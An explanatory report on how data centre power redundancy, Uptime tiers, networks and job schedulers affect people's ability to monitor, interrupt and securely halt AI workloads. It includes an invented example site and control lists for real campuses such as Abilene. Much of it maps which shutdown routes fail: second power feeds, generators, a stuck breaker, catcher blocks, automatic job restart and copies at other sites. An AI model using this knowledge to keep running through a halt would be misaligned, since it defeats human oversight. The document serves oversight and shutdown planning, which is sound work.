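# Data centre reliability tiers and the ability to monitor and shut down AI workloads

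## How an AI data centre is powered, connected and run

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses servers and the electricity supply, cooling and networks they need. Companies have used them for decades to host websites, business software and cloud services. An AI data centre contains the same kinds of equipment in different proportions. Most of its servers carry graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, which users need to train AI models or run finished ones for customers. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, notes that many sites now draw more than 100 to 500 megawatts (MW) and that companies have proposed campuses of 1,000 to 2,000 MW.

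Engineers design most of these buildings so that the computing never stops. NERC puts typical uptime requirements between 99% and 99.999%, which allows anything from three and a half days of downtime a year to about five minutes. To achieve this, builders install spare transformers, batteries, generators and cables, and switches that bring in the spares automatically. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, grades the resulting facilities in four classes called Tiers. The same equipment also keeps the computing running when someone wants it off. A transfer switch brings in the other supply whether the first was lost because a tree fell on a line or because an official ordered the power cut.

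### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site over transmission lines at more than 100 kilovolts (kV). A main transformer lowers it to between 13.8 and 34.5 kV to cross the site, and smaller transformers near the server halls lower it again, typically to 480 volts, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage. Along the way, the electricity passes through switchgear, which consists of cabinets of switches and circuit breakers. A breaker opens automatically when a fault sends too much current through it, and operators can also open it on purpose. The electricity then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with its electronics, and the power distribution units, which divide it among the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. The processor itself runs on about one volt, according to *EasyRider*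 (2026), a paper on power swings in AI training.

A rack of ordinary servers peaks at around 30 kilowatts (kW), while a rack of AI hardware exceeds 100 kW, according to *EasyRider*. Schneider Electric's *The hidden power infrastructure behind AI* (2026), a vendor's own account, describes a design that supplies up to 142 kW to a single NVIDIA GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs.

The most common type of UPS converts power twice. A rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into alternating current for the servers. The battery is connected between the two, so the inverter can draw from it if the incoming voltage fails. If the UPS itself breaks down, a fast electronic switch connects the servers directly to the utility or generator supply, and a manual bypass can be used when that switch is out of service. Even with one UPS, power can therefore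 reach the servers through the rectifier, the battery, the electronic bypass or the manual bypass. Some operators of very large sites instead put smaller batteries in or beside the racks. Opening a breaker further up the line then doesn't cut power to the servers until those batteries run out.

How long the batteries last depends on the kind of site. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for grid engineers, gives common runtimes of one to two minutes at the largest single-company sites, five minutes at cloud sites and colocation sites (where tenants place their own servers in a landlord's building), and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial customers. The batteries only need to last until the generators take over or the servers have shut down properly.

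Centres that only train models typically leave the servers off the UPS, Meier and colleagues report, because a training job regularly saves checkpoints of its progress and can resume from the last one after a power failure. The batteries cost more than the lost work. NERC adds that some training sites have no backup supply for much of their load. Cutting the grid connection at such a site stops the training, so anyone judging whether a shutdown will work first has to find out whether the servers have backup power.

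Where a data centre has generators, usually diesel, they take more than five seconds to start and then take up the load gradually. An automatic transfer switch moves the load over from the grid and moves it back once grid power returns. If somebody cuts the grid supply deliberately but doesn't lock it out, restoring it at the grid end puts the building back on its normal feed. Short or light running wears generators out, so they also have a minimum run time, which Meier and colleagues estimate at around 20 to 30 minutes. Their maximum run time depends on fuel. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026), written by a large colocation landlord about its own buildings, puts it at days or even weeks for an entire facility.

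*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), written for the regional grid operator PJM, describes how data centres in Virginia switched to on-site backup power after a fault on the grid. At 07:56, a conductor pulled free on a 230 kV line. Protective equipment cleared the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as designed, but the line's breakers then tried several times to reconnect the line, and the fault recurred. Within half a minute, data centres had taken 2,970 MW of load off the grid. The sudden loss raised the grid's voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect, removing another 1,099 MW by the preliminary count. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history. The customers moved the load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

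Nobody had asked the data centres to switch to backup power, and the grid operator had no warning. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the committee that reviewed the event, complained that data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" over a fault of this kind, and PJM is now considering rules that would make them stay connected during such faults. A utility that deliberately cut the line to one of these buildings to stop a workload should expect the same switch to backup power.

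Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant runs over plates on the chips and carries the heat to a distribution unit, which passes it to a second water circuit. Pumps move that water to chillers or cooling towers, which release the heat into the outside air. Air-cooled halls use fans to remove the heat. In most data centres, the cooling and the servers have separate power distribution. Cutting power to the cooling is therefore an indirect way to stop the computing, because servers have to shut down if the cooling fails and no backup takes over, but it risks damaging the hardware.

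Cooling also explains why a site draws more power from the grid than its servers use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. NERC gives values above 1.3 for some liquid-cooled sites, so 100 MW of servers at such a site would need more than 30 MW for everything else.

### Spare equipment: N, N+1 and 2N

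Engineers describe redundancy relative to N, the amount of equipment the load requires. If a group of racks draws 1 MW and each UPS unit can carry 250 kW, N is four units. Five units are N+1, the same ratio that CoreSite, another colocation provider, uses to explain the term. With five, any one unit can fail or go out of service for repair and the other four still carry the full load. If two fail together, the remaining three can supply only 750 kW.

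2N means two complete sets, here eight units in two groups of four. According to Caterpillar, which makes generators, an A side and a B side usually share the load evenly, and each server has two power cords, one for each side. Each side normally carries 500 kW. If the whole A side fails, the B side carries the full megawatt, which leaves the racks with N and no spare.

If an operator opens the breaker on side A to turn those racks off, they keep running on side B, because the design is meant to survive the loss of one side. The racks lose power only when the B breaker opens too. The notation shows how much equipment there is, but not what that equipment shares, which matters for shutting down as much as for staying up. If two sets of breakers take commands from the same control computer, a problem with that computer can keep both from opening.

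### Networks and control software

A large AI cluster has several networks. In the systems that NVIDIA documents for administrators, one very fast network connects the GPUs to each other, another connects the servers to storage, and an Ethernet network, the main network for most purposes here, carries ordinary traffic and software installation. A separate out-of-band network is for managing the equipment, including when the main network is down. It connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server, a small computer with its own network connection. The BMC can report temperature and power draw, and can switch the server on or off even if the server's operating system has crashed.

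At some sites, the out-of-band network is not fully separate from the main network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a reference design in which both run over the same physical Ethernet and are separated only by software settings. Those settings restrict users who try to cross from one network to the other, but they protect much less against a failed switch or a bad configuration, which could cut off both the ordinary and emergency views of the cluster at once.

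The control plane is the software operators use to start, stop and configure workloads. It includes a job scheduler, which assigns work to machines. Two common schedulers are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which comes from cloud services. NVIDIA's *Management Servers* recommends Slurm for the long first stage of training. The control plane needs very few machines. The same design lists two servers for the central management program, three for Kubernetes and two through which users submit Slurm jobs. From the central pair, an administrator can reinstall operating systems, change firmware and set power limits across the cluster. Those few machines are the most convenient place from which to stop everything, which also makes them an attractive target for intruders.

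What an operator has to stop depends on whether the cluster is training a model or serving one. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over large amounts of data. Thousands of GPUs work in step for days or weeks, and if one machine fails, the whole job stops. Meier and colleagues describe how the job then reconfigures itself and restarts, which can happen tens of times a day. NVIDIA sells a feature called Autonomous Job Recovery that monitors jobs and restarts them after failures it classifies as recoverable, much as a transfer switch automatically restores power. If an operator switches off one server to stop a training run, the run may restart shortly afterwards without that server.

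Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. The work comes in short, separate pieces, and many copies of the model may share it, so losing one machine affects only the requests on that machine. Stopping a served model therefore requires finding every copy. It is also more disruptive in the short run than stopping a training job, because customers notice at once, while a training job can usually resume with little loss.

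Power readings alone do not reliably show whether training or serving has ended. Power draw during training can fall by 30% to 50% almost instantly when a machine fails, and Meier and colleagues report drops of 80% to 90% in under a second during serving because requests arrive in bursts.

### Three tasks and four occasions

The people responsible for an AI workload may need to do three things.

- **Monitor** it: know what is running, on which machines and in what state, and notice when that information stops arriving.
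- **Interrupt** it: pause the work so that it can resume.
- **Halt it securely**: stop the work so that it cannot restart without authority, while the model's weights and the records of what happened stay protected.

An ordinary halt, unlike a secure one, does not prevent someone from restarting a training run. Cutting the power ends the run, but the last checkpoint remains in storage, and anyone with access to the scheduler can resume from it.

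Four situations call for these abilities, and their requirements conflict. When a training run behaves unexpectedly, the developer wants to pause it quickly and preserve everything for study, but a power cut would wipe the servers' working memory. When a government, a court or the developer itself orders a model withdrawn, stopping every copy matters more than speed, because copies may be running at several sites. A compromised cluster is harder to handle because the intruder may hold the control plane. The defenders then need to bypass it, perhaps through the out-of-band network or the breakers, and they also need the logs. In a physical emergency such as a fire, people's safety comes first, and staff may press the emergency power off (EPO), a control that immediately cuts power to a room or building, regardless of the effect on data.

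### The example site

The following site is invented, with round numbers to simplify the calculations. It supplies 100 MW to servers through 100 power blocks of 1 MW each. Every block has two feeds, A and B, and either can carry the block's full load. Each feed has one breaker between the batteries and the racks, so a block loses power as soon as both its breakers are open. The batteries last five minutes at full load, and the generators, which also run the cooling, have fuel for 48 hours.

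If each rack draws 142 kW, Schneider Electric's figure, a block holds seven racks, or 504 GPUs, and the site holds about 50,000. At a PUE of 1.3, the site would draw about 130 MW from the grid, including cooling. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a similar design load, 131 MW, for 100,000 GPUs of the older H100 class.

| Action at the example site | How long the servers keep running |
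|---|---|
| Cut the grid supply | About 48 hours |
| Cut the grid supply and block the generators | About 5 minutes |
| Open one breaker on every block | No effect |
| Open both breakers on every block | They stop at once |

Shutting down the whole site at the breakers requires opening all 200. If one sticks closed, its block of 504 GPUs keeps running. Those GPUs are more than enough to serve a model, even if the training run that needed the other 99 blocks has stopped.

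Three companies share the site. A landlord owns the building, the power equipment and the cooling. Its tenant, a cloud company, owns the servers, the networks inside the cluster and the control plane. An AI developer rents computing from the cloud company to run its model. This split follows common practice. *Activating the Colo Model*, a guide to colocation contracts from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the landlord as providing power, cooling, physical security and connectivity while the customer keeps control of its own equipment. NERC observes that such landlords do not know what their tenants are computing. The landlord at the example site can therefore open all 200 breakers but cannot tell which blocks hold the model in question, while the developer knows what the model is doing but has no access to the breakers.

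## What a reliability tier promises and what it leaves out

Shutting off the example site requires opening 200 breakers rather than 100 because its designers gave every rack a second power feed. Designers usually make such choices by aiming for one of the Uptime Institute's Tiers. According to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, the institute published its Topology standard, which grades the layout of a building's power and cooling, in 1996. A second volume, Operational Sustainability, covers how people run the building.

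Anyone planning a shutdown can use a site's Tier to identify events that won't turn its servers off, because the site has to survive those events to earn its rating.

### The test at each Tier

Uptime Institute (2021) defines each Tier by a result and leaves the choice of equipment to the designer.

A Tier I site has a UPS, dedicated cooling and an engine generator, with enough capacity for its load but none to spare. It has to keep computing when the utility supply fails. Most other failures can stop it, and staff have to shut the whole site down for maintenance.

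Tier II adds spare units, such as an extra UPS module, pump or generator, but electricity still follows a single path to the racks. With N+1 UPS modules, staff can take one out for repair without shutting down the racks, but a failure of the switchboard that all the modules feed cuts power to the racks.

At Tier III, which the institute calls "concurrently maintainable", staff must be able to take any component or path out of service for planned work while the computing continues. *Mission Related* (Traver, 2020), a set of slides by an Uptime vice-president, extends this to every valve, fitting and panel. Electricians need the power to a panel fully off before they work on it. Matt Stansberry, also of Uptime, told DatacenterDynamics that work on live equipment is "super dangerous" and that most owners build to Tier III so that their staff never have to do it. Tier III covers only planned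 work. A Tier III site may still have single points of failure, and a sudden fault or an operator's mistake can stop all or part of it.

Tier IV, "fault tolerant", extends the promise to unplanned failures. If a switchboard fails and takes down everything it feeds, the remaining equipment must still amount to N. The site must respond automatically. Tier IV also requires continuous cooling and physical separation between the redundant systems.

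The number of power paths to a rack matters most for switching it off. *The quest for 99.999%*, a brochure from the building-controls maker Siemens, divides the route into the power backbone, from the source to the UPS, and critical distribution, from the UPS to the servers. Tiers I and II need one path in each part. Tier III needs one live path and one alternate in the backbone, but two live paths in critical distribution. Tier IV needs two live paths in each part.

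Tiers III and IV therefore look the same at the rack. For someone cutting power at a breaker, the big change comes between Tiers II and III, where the second live feed appears. This is easy to miss because another table in the same brochure describes Tier III as having "only one path active". That describes the backbone fairly, but a reader who applied it to the racks would wrongly expect opening one breaker to shut them down.

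The example site has two live feeds to every block, so it could be Tier III or Tier IV. If its owner had built it to the Tier II minimum, each block would have one feed, and opening 100 breakers would shut the site down.

### TIA-942 and EN 50600

TIA-942, from the Telecommunications Industry Association, is one of two other standards with four-step scales that people often treat as interchangeable with the Tiers. Its ratings from 1 to 4 follow the same progression from basic capacity to fault tolerance, and *Data center tier comparison*, a chart from the colocation provider Flexential, puts both scales under one set of levels. But TIA-942 also covers cabling and telecommunications rooms, and it prescribes equipment and layout in more detail, whereas the Tiers specify outcomes. A building with a TIA-942 rating of 3 probably has two feeds to each rack, but the rating does not mean it has passed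 Uptime's tests.

EN 50600 is the European standard, and ISO 22237 is its international counterpart. It covers power, cooling, security and management systems. For the power supply it sets four availability classes, which Siemens summarises by counting sources and paths:

- **Class 1** has one source and one path, so a single fault or a maintenance job can interrupt the supply.
- **Class 2** has a redundant source but still a single path.
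- **Class 3** has redundant sources and several paths, and staff can work on one path while the others carry the load.
- **Class 4** has several sources and paths and tolerates any single event.

Here too, the extra path is added between the second and third steps. Siemens also quotes an EN 50600 clause on "additional power supplies", which take over when the normal ones fail. Their control systems must keep working when the primary or secondary supply is down, so cutting the power from outside should leave the generator controls working.

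### Design, construction and operation

A landlord who advertises a Tier III building may hold separate Uptime Institute certificates for its design, the finished building and its operation, or only some of these, or none. Only the Institute can certify a site against its standard, but anyone can get the text for free, and many owners have built to it without applying for a certificate.

For the design certificate, consultants review all the drawings and documents, including those for the building's own monitoring and automation. The certificate is valid for two years and shows that a building would meet the Tier if contractors followed the drawings, but Uptime Institute reports that contractors execute more than 85% of designs incorrectly. The institute sells the inspections that find such errors, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. Still, a large site can involve 50 different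 trades, which makes Stansberry's remark that "every project has mistakes" plausible.

For the second certificate, consultants visit the site, compare the equipment with the drawings and watch a series of tests. The last is a "pull the plug" test, in which the building has to carry its load without grid power. An assessor should ask for the record of that test. If the site passed, cutting the grid supply probably won't stop the servers.

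The operations certificate covers staffing, training, maintenance and procedures. Uptime Institute attributes more than 70% of downtime to human error, and Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes annual outage analysis report 2026* (2026) reports that failure to follow established procedures is still the main cause of outages from human error. Neither of the other two certificates tests whether staff follow procedures, so a site can have excellent switchgear and a Tier IV design award even if its night shift has never practised using the breakers.

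Uptime Institute says in *Tier Certification* that it has issued more than 4,000 awards in over 122 countries. It publishes the list of awards, so an assessor can quickly check which certificate a site holds.

### The uptime percentages

The current Tier standard does not contain the availability figures that many descriptions attach to the Tiers, most often 99.982% for Tier III and 99.995% for Tier IV. Those figures allow about 95 and 26 minutes of downtime a year. Uptime Institute removed all references to expected downtime per year in 2009, because the way people operate a site can change its availability a great deal, however good the design. Its abstract of the Topology standard still mentions "expected availability", but only as something to compare between sites, and gives no number.

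The figures are still quoted even though they were removed from the standard. *Facility Requirements for AI Data Centers*, an online study guide, lists both, and Flexential gives 99.671% for the lowest level. A Siemens brochure dated August 2025 gives 99.98% for Tier III and 99.99% for Tier IV, with 0.8 hours of downtime a year for Tier IV. That is almost twice the downtime that 99.995% implies for the same Tier. If a contract promises "Tier IV, 99.995%", the standard covers only the Tier IV rating, and the percentage is a separate promise.

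Actual performance can be much worse than either figure. For *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power specialists about equipment that fails early because AI loads swing so sharply. A single unnamed source who works on financing such sites put uptime at some of them closer to 80%, which would mean 73 days a year offline. Others described broken engine cranks and cracked turbines, and some, including the Uptime Institute, said that batteries installed to smooth the swings sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. Battery wear also matters to someone timing a shutdown, because a battery rated for five minutes when new may run out sooner once worn.

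An availability figure gives the share of time for which the servers have power. Even an accurate figure does not measure the ability to shut them down, so a site where none of the breakers can open could still score very well.

### The grid, the fuel and the emergency controls

Three parts of the Topology standard bear directly on an attempt to cut the power.

Uptime Institute's Tier standard treats the grid as an unreliable source of power. The institute holds that only on-site generation is reliable, citing 20 years of incident data from more than 1,000 data centres, and its 2018 update to the standard clarified the need for on-site generation. DatacenterDynamics explains that a utility supply is only an "economic alternative" because the owner doesn't control it and it may stop at any time for any reason. Only equipment permanently installed on the site counts towards a Tier. Traver calls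 the loss of utility power an "expected event" and reserves the word "outage" for the loss of the computing equipment itself.

In those terms, a utility disconnecting a rated site on an official's orders is an expected event. The building will switch to its own power supply, as the Virginia data centres did in July 2026.

The second is fuel. Sites must hold at least 12 hours' worth. Flexential lists this minimum for the lowest Tier, and it applies to all four because each Tier includes the requirements of the one below. The example site holds 48 hours' worth. The engines are unlikely to fail before the fuel runs out. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes the rule that generators at Tiers III and IV "shall not have a limitation on consecutive hours of operation" when carrying the N load. Owners of Tier I and II sites may install standby-rated engines, which the international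 rating standard limits to 200 hours a year, but that is still more than 16 times as long as the minimum fuel supply lasts. A regulator may set a lower limit on running hours for environmental reasons, but the engines can physically run past it.

The third is an exception for emergencies. A Tier IV site has to survive most human errors, such as opening the wrong breaker. According to Traver, it does not have to survive deliberate or accidental use of the emergency power-off (EPO), some activations of the fire suppression system, incorrectly connected computing equipment, or sabotage. So a building can hold the highest rating and still have one control that turns everything off.

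This only permits an EPO, so a rating doesn't show whether a site has one or which rooms it covers. An owner who worries about accidental presses has good reason to make the control as small and hard to reach as the safety rules allow.

### What a rating omits

The Tiers don't cover the tenant's equipment. Traver excludes redundancy among the servers from the calculation of N and warns that servers with one power cord can defeat the purpose of a Tier III or IV electrical system. These servers are easy to shut down because disconnecting their single feed turns them off. But some owners fit a small transfer switch at the rack that gives a single-corded server access to both feeds, and then both must be disconnected to turn it off. The building's certificate doesn't show which arrangement a tenant has chosen, so someone has to inspect the racks.

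Networks and workload software get even less attention. The Uptime Institute summary of what certification covers has 20 headings, from makeup water to occupational safety, and none is about the cluster's networks, the scheduler or the out-of-band network, though the 2018 update to the Topology standard did add a recommendation on where communications lines enter the building. Uptime reviews the building's monitoring, which can show that a hall is drawing 8 MW or that a pump has stopped, but not which model is running. A site could lose every log of its AI workloads without any effect on its Tier.

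A site with a Tier certificate may also have no staff prepared for a hostile event. The operations standard covers staffing, and certification includes physical security, but both aim to keep production going. Traver notes that malicious action can disrupt even a Tier IV site. The rating doesn't address an intruder who controls the cluster and wants to keep it running. Good training may even hinder a shutdown in that case, because technicians who have practised restoring power quickly will tend to restore it unless someone has told them why it is off.

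None of the four Tier definitions includes a test in which the computing has to stop. Tier III incidentally helps with shutdown, because if staff can take every component and path out of service for repair, each one must have some means of isolation that electricians know how to use safely. Staff normally isolate one side at a time so that the other can carry the load. To stop a rack, they would have to isolate both sides at once, which their maintenance procedures forbid. Sites at Tier III and above therefore have most of the equipment for a shutdown, but they usually lack a written procedure for it and a person with the authority to start it.

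### AI sites with less backup

Several large AI sites no longer fit the tier scale. The clearest case is Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta. Microsoft chose the location for its dependable utility supply and says in *Infinite scale* (2025) that it can therefore forgo "on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution" for the GPU fleet. It describes the result as "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year, for the price of 99.9%.

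Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, estimates the site's computing power at 636 MW and its cost at $24.1 billion. At Microsoft's figure of about 140 kW a rack, that is enough power for roughly 4,500 racks. Without a UPS or a generator, the GPU fleet would not meet even Tier I, which a server room in an ordinary office building can meet. Microsoft still expects the site to be available 99.99% of the time.

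Cutting the power from outside should work there. Microsoft describes nothing that would keep the GPUs running for long without the utility supply, and the racks are single-corded, so there is no second feed to disconnect. However, the site has energy storage to smooth out swings in demand. Microsoft doesn't give its capacity, so an assessor would need to find out whether it can power the racks and for how long. Microsoft also links its Fairwater sites by a dedicated long-distance network to move work between them, so a model could go on running in Wisconsin after the power is cut in Georgia.

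Microsoft's statement applies only to the GPU fleet, and other operators make the same distinction. According to Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, GPU clusters in countries with reliable grids often lack enough diesel generators for the full load. Operators keep UPS units and generators for storage, networking and orchestration software such as the scheduler. This is convenient for most shutdowns, because the GPUs lose power when the grid supply stops, but the logs survive and staff can still see the state of the cluster. It is also risky, because the scheduler and checkpoints survive too, so the job can restart when the grid supply returns. If an intruder controls the cluster, the model's weights remain on a storage system that still has power and a network connection.

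Analysys Mason also describes designs that share spare equipment instead of duplicating it. In a 4N/3 design, three of four units can carry the load, so the owner buys a third more capacity than the load needs instead of twice as much. In another design, one "catcher" block backs up several halls. Suppose ten of the example site's 1 MW blocks each had a single normal feed and shared one 1 MW catcher. An operator who opened all ten normal feeds could leave one block running on the catcher. As with a stuck breaker, that one block would be enough to serve a model. The shutdown list therefore has to include the catcher, even though it normally carries no load.

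The Uptime Institute thinks some owners are cutting too much redundancy. Its *AI Training Resiliency* (2025) recommends at least Tier III for sites where fast training matters, for two reasons. If a whole site goes down, the model can be lost and training has to start again. And a site that staff can't maintain while it runs could spend weeks shut down or at reduced capacity when major maintenance is due. The second reason is stronger, because losing the model would mean losing its checkpoints too, which should be rare where storage has its own backup. An owner who follows the advice gets easier maintenance, and also gets a second live power feed to each rack and generators that keep the GPUs running if outside power is cut.

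Some designers replace the generators with batteries. Uptime Institute gives the example of Verrus, a company that grew out of Google and designs data centres around software and batteries. If the outside power to a site with only batteries is cut, the site keeps running until the batteries are empty. That could take much longer than the five minutes at the example site, because such designs are meant to keep running through longer interruptions without generators.

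### A campus with no grid connection to cut

In West Texas, by contrast, Microsoft requires 99.999% reliability from a planned campus of 2.67 gigawatts (GW), Malik reports. Chris James, chief executive of Joulent, which is developing the site with the oil company Chevron, said the extra engineering delayed the first delivery of power from 2027 to 2028. As of November 2026, Chevron still expected to deliver power in 2028, according to the data centre directory Baxtel, which lists a gas plant with batteries and two kinds of turbine.

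The campus, near Pecos, will not start with a grid connection. A gas plant beside the data centre will supply it directly, an arrangement that Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* calls "behind the meter". Lee (2026), in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas*, also reports that the plant will initially have no grid connection. Orrick's *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026), an account by the company's law firm, mentions a 20-year power contract and a possible grid connection later.

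An order to the local utility would not cut power to such a site, because the site has no utility supply at first. The outside party able to cut the power would be the plant's operator, who would have to shut down or disconnect a whole set of turbines and batteries built to cover for one another. Cutting off the gas is another possibility, but Traver includes loss of gas among the expected events, so a plant built to Tier rules would need its own reserve. If the campus later connects to the grid, anyone who wants to cut its power from outside will have to deal with two suppliers instead of one.

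Fairwater and Pecos have the same tenant, but an outside power cut would have nearly opposite effects at the two sites. The Tiers don't predict this well. Fairwater depends entirely on grid power, which the standard gives no credit, while Pecos will at first get all its power from on-site generation, the kind the standard calls reliable. An assessor has to find out how the GPUs themselves are powered before concluding much from a Tier or the absence of one.

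### Stopping a rack at each Tier

The table below assumes that the owner built to the Tier's minimum requirements and that each server has a cord for every feed. No Tier rating specifies who may open the breakers or which racks run a particular model.

| Tier | What keeps running after one unplanned failure | Paths to open to stop a rack | What the rating does not tell an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
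| I | The racks, if only the utility supply fails; other failures can stop the site | One | Whether the owner added a second feed beyond the minimum |
| II | The racks, if a spare unit covers the failed one; a failed path stops them | One | Whether the generators can run without a limit on hours |
| III | Often the racks, on their second feed, but without a guarantee | Two | Where the single points of failure are, and whether the alternate path in the backbone switches in by itself |
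| IV | All the computing, without action by staff | Two | Whether the site has an EPO, and which racks it would turn off |

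## Finding out who owns and operates each control

Opening the example site's 200 breakers takes someone with access to the electrical rooms, someone trained to work there safely and someone with the right to cut power to a paying customer. These people may work for different companies. To find them, an assessor can draw up a control list, a table of everything at the site that can stop a workload, with names beside each entry.

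### How to draw up the list

Nine controls cover most sites: the utility breaker, generators, UPS, cooling, rack power, BMCs, network, scheduler and model endpoint, which is the address where customers send requests to a served model. The assessor needs four facts about each:

- **Owner**: the company that holds title to the equipment or the account.
- **Operator**: the company that runs it day to day.
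- **On-site hands**: the people who can physically reach it, including at night and on holidays.
- **Authority**: the person whose instruction those hands will follow, and the document that entitles that person to give it.

The owner may not be the company whose name is on the building. A CyrusOne colocation contract defines the landlord's facilities as property "owned, leased or operated" by the landlord. In H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement* (2024), H5 signs on behalf of separate companies that license out the individual buildings. Local tax records can help identify the owner. Haskell County's *Tax Abatement Agreement*, for a Texas site of the data centre developer Crusoe, names the owner as Haskell DC Owner, LLC.

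The best evidence of who operates each control is the part of the lease that divides responsibility for the equipment. For example, Temple Green Data and Rhodium Renewables' *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022), for another site in Texas, has an exhibit called "Division of Responsibility - Electrical Infrastructure". The staff roster shows who is on site. It should cover every shift, because the three outages described later in this section all began outside office hours.

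Authority is the hardest column to fill in. A technician who gets a call at 3 a.m. from a stranger at an AI developer will rightly refuse to cut the power. The list therefore needs to name someone whom the technician already knows how to verify, and a deputy. It also helps to note what each control depends on, because a breaker behind an electronic door is of little use if the door has no power.

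### Four ways to divide the controls

At an owner-operated site, one company controls everything except the utility breaker. It can decide internally who does what, but if it is unwilling to act or has an intruder in its systems, an outsider has no second company to turn to.

Under a wholesale lease, a tenant rents a whole building or several large halls and fills them with its own servers. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) describes a former crypto-mining site in Texas that Galaxy owns. The cloud company CoreWeave owns the AI chips there, and OpenAI may be using them. The landlord can cut power to a hall without affecting other tenants.

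In shared colocation, many tenants depend on the same generators, batteries and cooling, so a building-level shutdown affects all of them. To shut down only one customer, the landlord has to find the breakers that feed that customer's racks. The customer usually has a licence, which gives it fewer rights than a lease. Centersquare's *Master Services Agreement* (2024), for example, grants "a license to utilize space and power".

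A cloud customer owns no hardware at the site. It can stop its own jobs and close its model endpoint, but it may not know which building they run in. The cloud company can move these workloads between machines, so a list of the racks they run on may be out of date within hours.

Many AI sites combine these arrangements. TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* includes an agreement for a site in Hale County, Texas, where the data centre company Aligned owns the land, a second company leases part of it, and Fluidstack subleases from that second company. Google is also involved in some of these deals. Cipher, Fluidstack and Google's *Recognition Agreement* (2025) covers a different Texas site, which a Cipher company owns and Fluidstack leases. Google is neither landlord nor tenant there, so an assessor would need to find out what rights over the site, if any, the agreement gives Google.

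### The list for the example site

The example site combines a wholesale lease with cloud rental.

| Control | Owner | Operator | On-site hands | Authority to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility breaker | Utility | Utility | None | Utility's control room |
| Generators | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord's technicians | Landlord's site manager |
| UPS | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord's technicians | Landlord's site manager |
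| Cooling | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord's technicians | Landlord's site manager |
| Rack power (200 breakers) | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord's technicians | Landlord, at the cloud company's request |
| BMCs | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's technicians, by day | Cloud company's duty manager |
| Network | Cloud company; landlord where outside fibre enters | Cloud company | Technicians of both | Cloud company's duty manager |
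| Scheduler | Cloud company | Cloud company | None needed | Cloud company; developer for its own jobs |
| Model endpoint | Developer | Developer | None needed | Developer's duty manager |

The developer appears only in the last two rows, and the landlord hardly appears after the first five. Suppose the developer's model runs on 30 of the 100 blocks and the developer loses access to its software. To stop the model by cutting power, someone has to open the 60 breakers on those blocks. The landlord can open them but doesn't know which 60 they are. If it opens all 200, it also turns off the other 70 blocks, whose 35,280 GPUs are doing other people's work.

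The developer can't instruct the landlord directly either, because they have no contract with each other. Its request has to go through the cloud company, which is also the only party that can match jobs to blocks. If an intruder controls the cloud company's control plane, the information about which jobs run on which blocks may be missing or false when the landlord needs it.

Part of the problem is easy to solve because the wiring that connects racks to blocks rarely changes. The cloud company can give the landlord a record of it to keep outside the cluster. The assignment of jobs to racks changes much more often. A developer can make that part of the list stable too by reserving whole blocks for its model, but it loses some flexibility.

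### The list for Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which runs OpenAI's workloads, shows how much of such a list an outsider can fill in. According to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026), a joint venture of Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the data centre, which is on a campus of the energy company Lancium. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Valued at $10 Billion in New Funding Round* (2025) describes Crusoe as operating the complex. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It puts the power for computing equipment at 824 MW as of July 2026, about eight times that of the example site. When the first phase opened, Crusoe (2025) announced that it runs on Oracle's cloud service.

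| Control | Where the public record points | What an assessor should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Utility breaker | The utility, on Lancium's campus | Whose name is on the electricity contract |
| Generators, UPS, cooling, rack power | Joint venture as owner, Crusoe as operator | Whether the lease gives Oracle any of the electrical equipment |
| BMCs, network | Oracle | Whether OpenAI's staff have administrator access |
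| Scheduler | Oracle or OpenAI | Who can suspend all jobs, and who can restart them |
| Model endpoint | OpenAI | Which other sites serve the same model |

The companies in the middle column are inferences from who owns and runs what. The sources disagree about who leases the site, which affects who can instruct Crusoe. PFI describes it as leased to both OpenAI and Oracle. According to a report in The Information, quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Oracle leases it for 15 years and rents the chips to OpenAI. If OpenAI is a party to the lease, it may be able to instruct Crusoe directly. If it isn't, its request to cut power has to pass through Oracle, as the developer's does at the example site.

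Abilene is simpler than the example site in that OpenAI is the only user Epoch AI lists, so opening any breaker there would probably stop only OpenAI's work. It could still stop inference when the aim was to stop training, or the reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* reports that the first two of the campus's eight buildings were running both.

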